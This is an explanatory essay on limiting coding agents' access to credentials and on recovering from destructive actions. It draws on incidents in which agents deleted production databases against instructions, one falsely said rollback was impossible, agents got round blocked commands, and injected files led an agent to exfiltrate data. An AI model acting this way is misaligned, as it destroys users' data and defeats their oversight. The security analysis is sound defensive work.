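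An agent may be able to read a credential, use it, or send it elsewhere without being able to do the other two. Docker's *Credentials* describes how a Docker sandbox for coding agents can connect to the helper program that holds a developer's unlocked SSH keys. Commands in the sandbox can ask the helper for signatures, which is enough to log in to a server, but they can't read or copy the private key. By contrast, an agent with a database password and no network connection can read the password but can't log in with it or send it to anyone.

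Four designs limit these abilities. File restrictions stop commands from opening particular files. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, contains only the files somebody makes available to it. Egress control limits which outside addresses commands can reach. A credential broker holds the secret elsewhere and attaches it to a request after the request has left the agent.

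| Design | Reading the secret | Using it | Sending it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| File restrictions | Stops it for the listed files | Stops it, unless a helper program or another copy gives the same access | Stops it, since there is no value to send |
| Separate virtual machine | Stops it for secrets left outside | Stops it, unless a program outside acts for the agent | Stops it for secrets left outside |
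| Egress control | No effect | Stops it only at blocked addresses | Stops it only at blocked addresses |
| Credential broker | Stops it | No effect at the services it covers | Stops it for the secret, but not for other data |

### Remedies for the stolen cloud keys

In Anthropic's exercise, Claude sent out cloud keys in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, an employee who had pasted in the prompt. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences compare actions with what the user wants, so there was no mismatch to detect. It adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

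Anthropic concludes that only controls on the environment could have stopped this attack. File restrictions would have kept the agent from reaching the folder with the keys, and egress control would have blocked the upload whatever the reason for it.

Either file restrictions or egress control would have been enough here, but file restrictions protect only the files somebody remembered to list. Egress control also covers forgotten keys, but it doesn't stop an agent from using a key at an address the company allows. If the company had allowed Amazon's address so that agents could read its storage, Claude could still have used the stolen keys there.

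Network limits and file limits can each fail if a team uses only one of them. Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code's sandbox warns that a compromised agent could send out SSH keys without network limits, and could change system files to gain network access without file limits.

### An approved address as a grant of power

Anthropic's other case involved Claude Cowork, which can reach only approved addresses. These included Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. A third party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could get data out through the API. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to that account. The sandbox worked as designed and allowed the upload because the API was an approved address.

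No secret of the user's left the machine. The attacker supplied the credential, so hiding the user's keys wouldn't have helped.

Anthropic now treats each entry on its list of approved addresses as a grant of every function reachable there. It had previously treated the list as a filter on destinations. Its fix was a proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards a request to Anthropic's API only if the request carries the session token issued to that machine, so requests with an attacker's key are rejected. Anthropic's servers couldn't have made this check because they can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's program.

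The same reasoning applies to other companies' addresses. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* tells customers to allow the exact storage address to which its cloud agents upload screenshots, and not to allow every Amazon storage address in the region. An attacker can rent storage there too. GitHub lets customers of its Copilot agent go narrower than a whole site and allow a single path, such as one project's folder on a package server. But path rules help only where the safe and unsafe functions have different paths.

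By default, Claude Code's own network filter reads the name of the site that a program asks for but doesn't decrypt the connection. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could use this gap to reach a site outside the list of allowed sites.

### Claude Code's sandbox and Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic isolates Claude Code and Cowork differently because it expects their users to have different technical skills. Developers can usually read a shell command and judge whether to approve it, and Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. Many office workers can't judge shell commands, so Cowork relies on a fixed boundary.

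| | Claude Code's sandbox | Cowork's virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| What runs inside | Shell commands and the programs they start | Code that the agent runs |
| What runs outside | File tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) | The agent loop and local MCP servers |
| Files it leaves readable | Nearly the whole computer | The folder the user selects and the `.claude` folder |
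| Files it leaves writable | The project folder and a temporary folder, unless the user adds others | The selected folder, unless the user makes it read-only |
| Credentials it leaves readable | Saved keys and environment variables, unless somebody lists them for protection | Any in the available folders, while the user's logins stay in the computer's keychain |

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, an older version of the sandbox documentation, lists `~/.aws/credentials` and `~/.ssh/` among the places commands can read by default. If the online shop's developer turned on the sandbox without further settings, commands could therefore still read nearly all nine items on her machine. A virtual machine with access only to her project folder would hide her Amazon keys, SSH keys and shell history, but it would still expose the `.env` file and any token in a saved approval, because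 both are in the project.

A developer can close many of these gaps. In the current version of the sandbox, she can list a credential under "deny", which blocks the file or removes the environment variable before each sandboxed command. Anthropic supplies no default list, so a file she forgets to list remains readable. The setting applies only to sandboxed shell commands. Claude's file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox, so it could still open a denied file unless a separate permission rule forbids it.

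When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. In manual mode the user is asked to approve the retry, and in auto mode the classifier decides. If the user has already written a rule allowing that kind of command, the retry needs no further approval. A strict setting turns these retries off. Code running inside Cowork's virtual machine has no equivalent exemption.

Cowork isn't a coding product, so a developer can't simply switch to it for this protection. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests running the whole program, including its file tools and MCP servers, inside a container or virtual machine.

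### Costs and measured benefits

Claude Code's users saw 84% fewer permission prompts after Anthropic introduced sandboxing, because commands within the sandbox's limits could run without approval. The reduction matters because people treat frequent prompts carelessly.

To use the sandbox, Linux users must install two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu may also need an extra security profile. On Windows, the sandbox runs only in the Linux environment that Windows offers. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, so a company that depends on it has to change that setting.

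Tasks that need the network cause more trouble. Most database drivers don't use the sandbox's proxy, so they can't connect even to an approved address. On a Mac, the cloud management tools `gcloud` and `terraform` may also fail to connect because they can't verify secure connections. Anthropic's usual remedy is to exempt the command from the sandbox, which lets it run with the developer's full access and stored logins. A team that needs these tools may therefore end up running the commands most able to damage production outside the sandbox.

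Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors employees' computers for suspicious activity, but it can't detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, though it concedes that this isn't live monitoring.

Logs from the agent program can restore some of the lost detail. OpenAI (2026) describes how its security team uses records of Codex's prompts, approvals, tool results and blocked connections. When monitoring software reports a suspicious command, these records help the team find out what the user had asked for. But a log of prompts can contain passwords that users pasted into them, so the company has to protect the log too.

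It is harder to establish how well the boundaries hold. Anthropic says the standard components in its products have been dependable, and the part that failed was its own proxy. Rashidi reports that contestants at the hacking competition Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules required an attack to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, so persuading the model to say something forbidden didn't count.

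Nobody seems to have compared these designs directly. Rashidi's survey includes five papers on isolation and six on access control, and none of them tested its approach against the other kind on a shared benchmark. Only one paper dealt mainly with egress control, and it studied messages between agents. So a company can't look up whether a narrower token or a stricter sandbox would prevent more harm.

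### One brokered request, step by step

OpenAI offers a broker to developers who build their own agents and run them in its hosted sandboxes. The sample task in its documentation looks up the details of a GitHub account:

1. A developer stores the GitHub token in a vault outside the sandbox. She names the variable `GITHUB_TOKEN` and lists `api.github.com` as the only address that may receive the token.
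2. The sandbox starts with a meaningless placeholder in `GITHUB_TOKEN`.
3. The agent runs a `curl` command that puts the variable's value in the request's authorization header. The request leaves the sandbox with the placeholder in it.
4. The broker, here a network proxy, checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
5. GitHub checks the token and returns the account details, which reach the agent.

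| Party | What it sees |
|---|---|
| Agent | The placeholder, its own request and GitHub's reply |
| Broker | The placeholder, the real token and the request |
| GitHub | The request with the real token |

If the agent prints the variable, it gets the placeholder. If somebody tricks it into sending that value to a stranger, the stranger gets nothing useful.

The developer has to list the addresses the sandbox may connect to and, separately, the addresses where the broker may supply this token. An agent could therefore reach a package server without the broker giving that server the GitHub token.

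A broker has to decrypt an encrypted request to change it, so whoever runs the broker can read the traffic. Claude Code has a similar feature, called masking, which works only if the user lets its proxy decrypt connections.

Docker's broker normally overwrites the authorization header, whatever the agent put there. An experimental alternative replaces a placeholder with the real secret wherever the placeholder appears in a request to the chosen address. If the service at that address lets callers post comments, an agent could put the placeholder in a comment, which would apparently publish the real secret where the agent could read it. Docker recommends the header method where possible.

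Placeholders also don't work for every task. A program can't calculate a signature with a key it doesn't have. Amazon's services require signed requests, so Claude Code's proxy signs them again with the real keys, but it can't do this for some kinds of upload. For tasks where placeholders don't work, OpenAI suggests keeping the credential in the company's own application and giving the agent a tool that performs the operation. If the tool performs only that operation, it also limits what the agent can do.

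Removing a secret from the vault doesn't end the access it gave. The original token remains valid at GitHub, and a running session continues. The company has to revoke the token and stop the session separately.

### How Codex, Copilot and Cursor handle secrets

All three companies offer cloud agents, which work on remote machines while the developer does something else. Their documentation describes several kinds of secret:

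| Agent | Kind of secret | Can the agent's commands read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Secrets | No, Codex removes them before the agent starts |
| Codex | Environment variables | Yes |
| Copilot | "Agents" secrets | Yes, though GitHub masks them in session logs |
| Copilot | Secrets whose names start with `COPILOT_MCP_` | Not as environment variables, since only MCP servers receive them |
| Cursor | Runtime secrets | Yes, though Cursor redacts them from what the model sees |
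| Cursor | Build secrets | No, only the Docker build receives them |

Codex has the strictest default. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, a setup script can use a secret to install private packages, but Codex removes the secret before the agent starts. Internet access is also off while the agent works unless the customer enables it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists theft of code or secrets among the risks of enabling it, and advises customers to allow only the domains and request methods they need.

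This arrangement suits tasks that need a secret only for installation. If the agent must log in to a staging database during its tests, somebody has to provide the password another way, and putting it in an environment variable would let the agent read it. A secret that the setup script writes to a file could also remain after Codex removes the original. Codex can keep a copy of the prepared container for up to 12 hours, and in business accounts everyone with access to the environment shares that copy.

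On 8 May 2026, GitHub gave Copilot's cloud agent its own category of secrets (*More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). The agent can't read the secrets stored for the team's build pipelines, according to GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*. A deployment key stored there is therefore unavailable to the agent unless an administrator also adds it to the agent's own secrets. Copilot also has a firewall, on by default, that allows connections to package servers and other approved addresses. GitHub says the firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or setup steps, and that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

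Cursor's redaction keeps runtime secrets out of tool results, chat transcripts and commits. But the values are still in environment variables, so a program the agent runs can use them or send them to an outside server. Cursor's cloud agents have internet access by default and run every terminal command without asking for approval. Cursor warns that prompt injection could cause the agents to upload code, and it offers settings that limit which addresses they can reach. It recommends short-lived identity tokens over stored keys for cloud roles and internal services.

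OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that even if a company stores a secret in a vault, code written by the agent can read it once the company copies it into the agent's environment.

### What hiding a key doesn't change

A broker prevents an agent from reading a key, but doesn't narrow what the key permits. Let *E* again be the set of requests the service would accept with the token, and let *F* be the set the broker forwards. The agent can make every request in

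*E* ∩ *F*

If the broker checks only the address, *F* includes every request to that address. If PocketOS's agent had used such a broker with the same account token, the broker would have forwarded the command that deleted the volume, even if the agent had never seen the token.

A broker might still have prevented that deletion. If PocketOS had kept the token only in a broker and attached it only to sessions that manage domains, the agent working on staging would have had no token to find. The protection would have come from limiting which sessions could use the token, as well as from hiding it.

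In *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*, Gold (2026), an infrastructure engineer, argues the opposite, that broad access is worth the risk. He gives his agents SSH keys, a Gmail password and other secrets through a vault. Commands retrieve the secrets by name, so the values usually stay out of the prompt. The agents can still read the values if they need to, so the vault doesn't keep secrets out of their reach as a broker would.

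Gold's main argument is productivity. An agent with production access can investigate an outage, deploy a fix and check that it worked, which Gold would otherwise have to do himself. He compares granting this access to trusting an inexperienced colleague who might fall for a phishing email. He also thinks the newest models are much harder to trick than older ones, and he gives them this access only when they work on code he trusts.

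Some evidence supports his view of the models. Anthropic reports that single injection attempts succeeded about 0.1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7 on one benchmark, and that the rate rose to around 5–6% with 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. But injection is only one cause of harm. PocketOS lost its database without an attacker, and Gold runs agents in containers partly because they make mistakes such as deleting the wrong directory. He offers no measurements of his own, and he works on AI infrastructure at Clor, the company whose vault he uses.

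Gold acknowledges that an agent that never sees his SSH key can still delete the whole system if it gets a root shell on his production server. He says a proxy can restrict access, make it easier to revoke, and keep a record, but won't protect production if the agent still has root.

Gold is right about that, but it is a reason to give the agent less than root wherever the task allows. He calls least privilege the ideal but doubts that current controls are fine enough to apply it without constantly getting in the way. They are probably fine enough for some of the work he describes. An agent can read logs through a read-only account and start a deployment through a tool that does nothing else. Repairing a broken server by hand may require root, in which case hiding the key does little to protect the server.

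## Limiting and reversing the damage of a permitted action

When a task requires a dangerous permission, such as the ability to delete unused servers, a narrow token can't prevent harm if the agent picks the wrong target. The damage then depends on what else the agent could reach and whether anyone can undo the deletion.

### How Grigorev lost his production database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes how Claude Code deleted the club's course platform from AWS on 26 February 2026.

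He managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the real resources it manages. The command `terraform plan` compares the description with the state file and lists the changes needed, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state file. Some details below come from a later interview with Grigorev, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

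1. Grigorev was moving a second website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the platform's Terraform setup, although Claude advised him to keep the two separate.
2. At about 10 p.m. Claude ran `plan` on his new laptop. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform assumed that nothing existed yet and listed about a hundred resources to create, where he expected five or six. Claude was already applying the plan, because he had turned off permission checks. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.
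3. He told Claude to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those, leaving production alone.
4. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the laptop and pointed Claude to it. Claude unpacked it, and the old state file, which listed the real platform, replaced the new one. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. Claude had trouble deleting the resources one at a time and said it would run `terraform destroy` instead. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it go ahead. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the platform's database, network and servers.

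With the state file from an hour earlier, the same command should have deleted only the duplicates. Grigorev had asked Claude to delete things in that account, so it needed permission to do so. A token limited to the duplicates would have required a reliable list of them, and making that list was part of the task.

Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 a.m., but the backups were gone too. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, when a customer deletes a database, AWS also deletes its automated backups unless the customer chooses to keep them. Around midnight he upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a copy that he couldn't see. About 24 hours after the deletion, they restored it, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

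Grigorev was lucky that the recovery worked, because AWS says only that recovery "might be possible" for up to six days after an accidental deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that the command wiped both sites, but he mentions losing only the course platform.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with the agent from Replit, which also hosts its customers' apps. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period without changes, and repeated it eleven times in capital letters.

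Replit used a single database for development and production, so an agent working on the app could change live data directly. SaaStr hadn't realized this. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data and called the deletion "unacceptable" (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*).

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. It also said it had "panicked" when some database queries came back empty, but that statement is no better evidence of its motive than the PocketOS agent's confession. The Stack points out that Lemkin didn't publish his full sequence of prompts, and doubts that a quickly built test project counts as production. Lemkin described it as a demo app that held real data, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

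| | Grigorev's agent | Replit's agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it could delete | A whole platform, including its database, network and automated backups | Data in the app's only database |
| Why it had that access | Grigorev combined two projects and turned off permission checks | Replit gave development and production the same database |
| What the user had told it | Delete only the duplicates | Change nothing |
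| How the data came back | AWS staff restored a hidden copy | Lemkin used Replit's rollback |

Both agents had instructions that ruled out the deletion, and both had access that allowed it.

### Separate accounts and read-only access

A company can put production in its own cloud account. AWS allows no access between accounts by default, and it charges for usage, not per account. If Grigorev's course platform had been in a separate account and Claude had held no credentials for it, `terraform destroy` couldn't have deleted the platform, even with the wrong state file.

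He still uses one account because he works alone and doesn't want the extra administration, but he moved the new site into its own Terraform project. This limits what one `destroy` command can delete, though an agent with his credentials could still reach both projects.

Even when development and production are separated, an agent can still damage production through the changes that get deployed there. Replit now gives each published app its own production database, which the agent can't modify directly. But when the user publishes an update, Replit also applies the agent's schema changes from the development database to production. If the agent removed a column, publishing would delete the customer data in it. Replit flags such changes and waits for the user's approval.

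Users can also undo the separation between development and production databases. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a Replit customer calls separate databases "a little annoying", and a reply suggests connecting the live app to the development database.

An agent that only has to investigate a problem needs only read access. Replit's agent reads production data from a replica, a copy that Replit keeps up to date and the agent can't change. The agent could still copy customers' records into its prompt or send them elsewhere. It could also change production data if it found a password that permits writing. Replit's production connection string contains one, and Replit tells users not to paste the string into a chat.

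### Deletion protection and delayed deletion

Deletion protection blocks the deletion of a resource until somebody turns the protection off. Amazon has offered it for databases since 2018, and AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) explains that it applies to the web console, the command line and the API. It is on by default for databases customers create in the console, but Grigorev had created his with Terraform, and he turned the protection on only after the loss.

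However, a single `modify-db-instance` command turns deletion protection off, so an agent whose deletion is refused could run that command and try again. The protection therefore limits an agent only if the agent can't change the database's settings or give itself a role that can. That restriction also prevents the agent from making routine changes to those settings. Deletion protection wouldn't have helped Lemkin, because it prevents deletion of the database but not of the rows in it.

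With delayed deletion, the service cuts off access immediately but keeps the data for a fixed period. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days, and Railway introduced a 48-hour delay for API deletions after the PocketOS incident. The retained copy includes everything up to the moment of deletion, whereas an old backup lacks any changes made since it was taken.

The app is down until somebody restores the data, and someone has to notice the loss before the deletion delay ends. Customers will report a missing shop database within minutes, but a company might not miss an archive it opens once a year. The delay also applies only to the operations the provider chose. At Replit, recovering deleted rows is a separate process from recovering a removed database.

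### Backups under different credentials

A backup is useful only if the agent that destroys the original can't also destroy the copy. Grigorev now exports his data every night to files that Terraform doesn't manage. A nightly script also restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query to check that it works.

These files would survive another `terraform destroy`. But he doesn't mention separate credentials for them, so an agent with broad access to his account could probably delete them with other commands. He has turned on versioning, which makes permanent deletion harder by keeping earlier versions of deleted files.

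AWS's Backup Vault Lock is stricter. AWS (2022) describes two modes. In governance mode, anyone with the right permissions can remove the lock. In compliance mode, even the account's root user can't remove it after a set date. That date must be at least 72 hours after the customer creates the lock, which leaves time to correct a mistake but leaves the backups exposed until then. After that date, the customer has to keep and pay for every backup in the vault until that backup expires.

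Restoring a backup still loses any changes made since it ran. If the last backup ran at 2 a.m. and the deletion happens at 11 p.m., 21 hours of work are lost. Point-in-time recovery reduces this loss by recording changes continuously. Replit keeps seven days of this history for production databases by default, and a user can restore the data as it was at any second in that period.

Restoring is itself risky because it replaces the live data. Replit warns that after a restore, users can go to an earlier point but not a later one. An agent that tries to repair its own mistake could therefore erase a day of new orders.

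### Reviewed plans and a second person's approval

A Terraform plan lists the resources that a change would affect. A plan for the `terraform destroy` command would have listed the course platform's database, which the command itself doesn't show. Grigorev had already noticed one problem that evening from the length of a plan, but only after Claude had started applying it. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

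For larger teams, he recommends Atlantis, a tool that applies changes to production only through the team's build pipeline. This lets the agent propose a change without holding the credentials to make it. A plan covers only changes made through Terraform, so there was none to review when Claude deleted duplicates with AWS's command-line tool. Reviewers may also skim a long plan, just as they skim approval prompts.

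A careful reviewer can also share the agent's mistake. Grigorev saw the `destroy` command and accepted it because he, too, thought the state file listed only duplicates. A colleague who hadn't spent the evening on the cleanup might have asked what was in the file.

A company can require a second person's approval for a short list of operations. I would include deleting a production database or its backups, turning off their protection, restoring over live data, and exporting customer records. The agent's credentials must not permit these operations, because otherwise it could skip the approval. The list has to stay short, or the second person will start approving requests without reading them.

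Companies may have to build this approval step themselves. AWS offers multi-party approval for one type of backup vault, but AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes it as a way to recover backups when the owner's account is inaccessible, not as a check on deletion. A person working alone has no colleague to ask, and Grigorev considers approving his own requests in Atlantis overkill. Delayed deletion offers some of the same benefit by giving that person time to reconsider.

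### What 100 attempts would cost

Suppose agents make 100 out-of-scope attempts to delete a database, each in a different project, so that the losses add up. The dollar figures below are invented:

- 20 attempts target a production database and 80 target a staging database.
- A check at the moment of action misses 17% of both kinds.
- Losing a production database for good costs $500,000, and rebuilding a staging database costs $1,000.
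- With recoverable deletion, a production database comes back 95% of the time, after an outage that costs $20,000. Otherwise the company loses the full $500,000.

If *L* is the average loss from a production attempt that gets past the check, then:

expected loss = 0.17 × (20 × *L* + 80 × $1,000)

With a staging-only token, *L* is zero because the production service rejects the request. With recoverable deletion, *L* is 0.95 × $20,000 + 0.05 × $500,000 = $44,000.

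| Arrangement | *L* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Broad token | $500,000 | $1,713,600 |
| Staging-only token | $0 | $13,600 |
| Broad token with recoverable deletion | $44,000 | $163,200 |

The 17% miss rate comes from Anthropic's small March 2026 test of auto mode and is only illustrative, since nobody knows the rate for deletions in ordinary work. A different rate would multiply all three results by the same factor, so the comparison would still hold. The check would have to miss only about 1 attempt in 740 to bring the broad token's expected loss down to $13,600.

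The other assumptions matter more. If agents find a forgotten production key in 2 of the 20 production attempts, the staging-only loss rises to $183,600, which is more than the $163,200 loss with recoverable deletion. Just over half of that $163,200 comes from the 5% of recoveries that fail, which is a good reason to test backups as Grigorev now does. The table also leaves out a drawback of the staging-only token, which is that an agent holding one can't do any work on production.

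### Why recovery doesn't help with leaks

A company can undo a deletion by restoring the data from another copy. Restoring the database doesn't undo a leak, because somebody else still has the data. The company can revoke a leaked password, but it has no equivalent remedy for information such as a customer's medical history.

Suppose 5 of the 20 production attempts send customer data to a stranger instead of deleting it, and each leak also costs $500,000. The expected loss with recoverable deletion more than triples, to $550,800. The other two results stay the same, as long as staging contains no real customer data.

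Backups can make leaks more likely, because each copy is another place data can leak from. Grigorev says his nightly export lets him experiment on a local database with real production data. This puts students' submissions on a machine where he also runs agents.

### What agents change about ordinary practice

Little of this is specific to AI. Long before coding agents existed, people deleted production databases by accident, and engineers recommended separate environments, tested backups and deletion protection. A service enforces permissions the same way whether a person or an agent sends the request, and a backup restores the same data. Grigorev blames himself, not Claude, for the loss.

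Agents make some mistakes harder to catch, partly because they act so quickly. Grigorev was still working out why the Terraform plan included a hundred new resources when Claude began creating them, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

Volume also matters. Suppose one command in 10,000 does serious damage. A developer who types 50 commands a day would cause such damage about once every 200 working days. A company whose agents run 5,000 commands a day would see it about every two days, even if the agents were no more error-prone than the developer.

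Agents may also persist after a refusal. Prisma, which makes database tools, writes that when its warnings block an automated run, the error message includes the option that bypasses them, and agents often use it. In one case it cites, an agent asked to change a single field deleted 87 tables because the settings file pointed at production. Grigorev recounts a post about an agent that was blocked from running a deletion command, so it wrote a Python script that did the same thing. These are anecdotes, and Prisma is promoting its own safeguards, but the accounts match workarounds Anthropic has observed in its models.

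Safeguards that rely on hesitation are less effective against a persistent agent. AWS's web console makes a person type "delete me" before it deletes a database, which gives them a moment to reconsider. The command-line version, which an agent would normally use, only needs the right options. Withholding a permission works as well against an agent as against a person because it doesn't rely on hesitation.

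Agents also let people without operations experience build and run live software. SaaStr had never considered that its app might have only one database, and Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, didn't know that deleting a database could delete its backups. Well-known practices protect such users only if the platform applies them by default. Replit began doing this with separate databases after Lemkin's loss.
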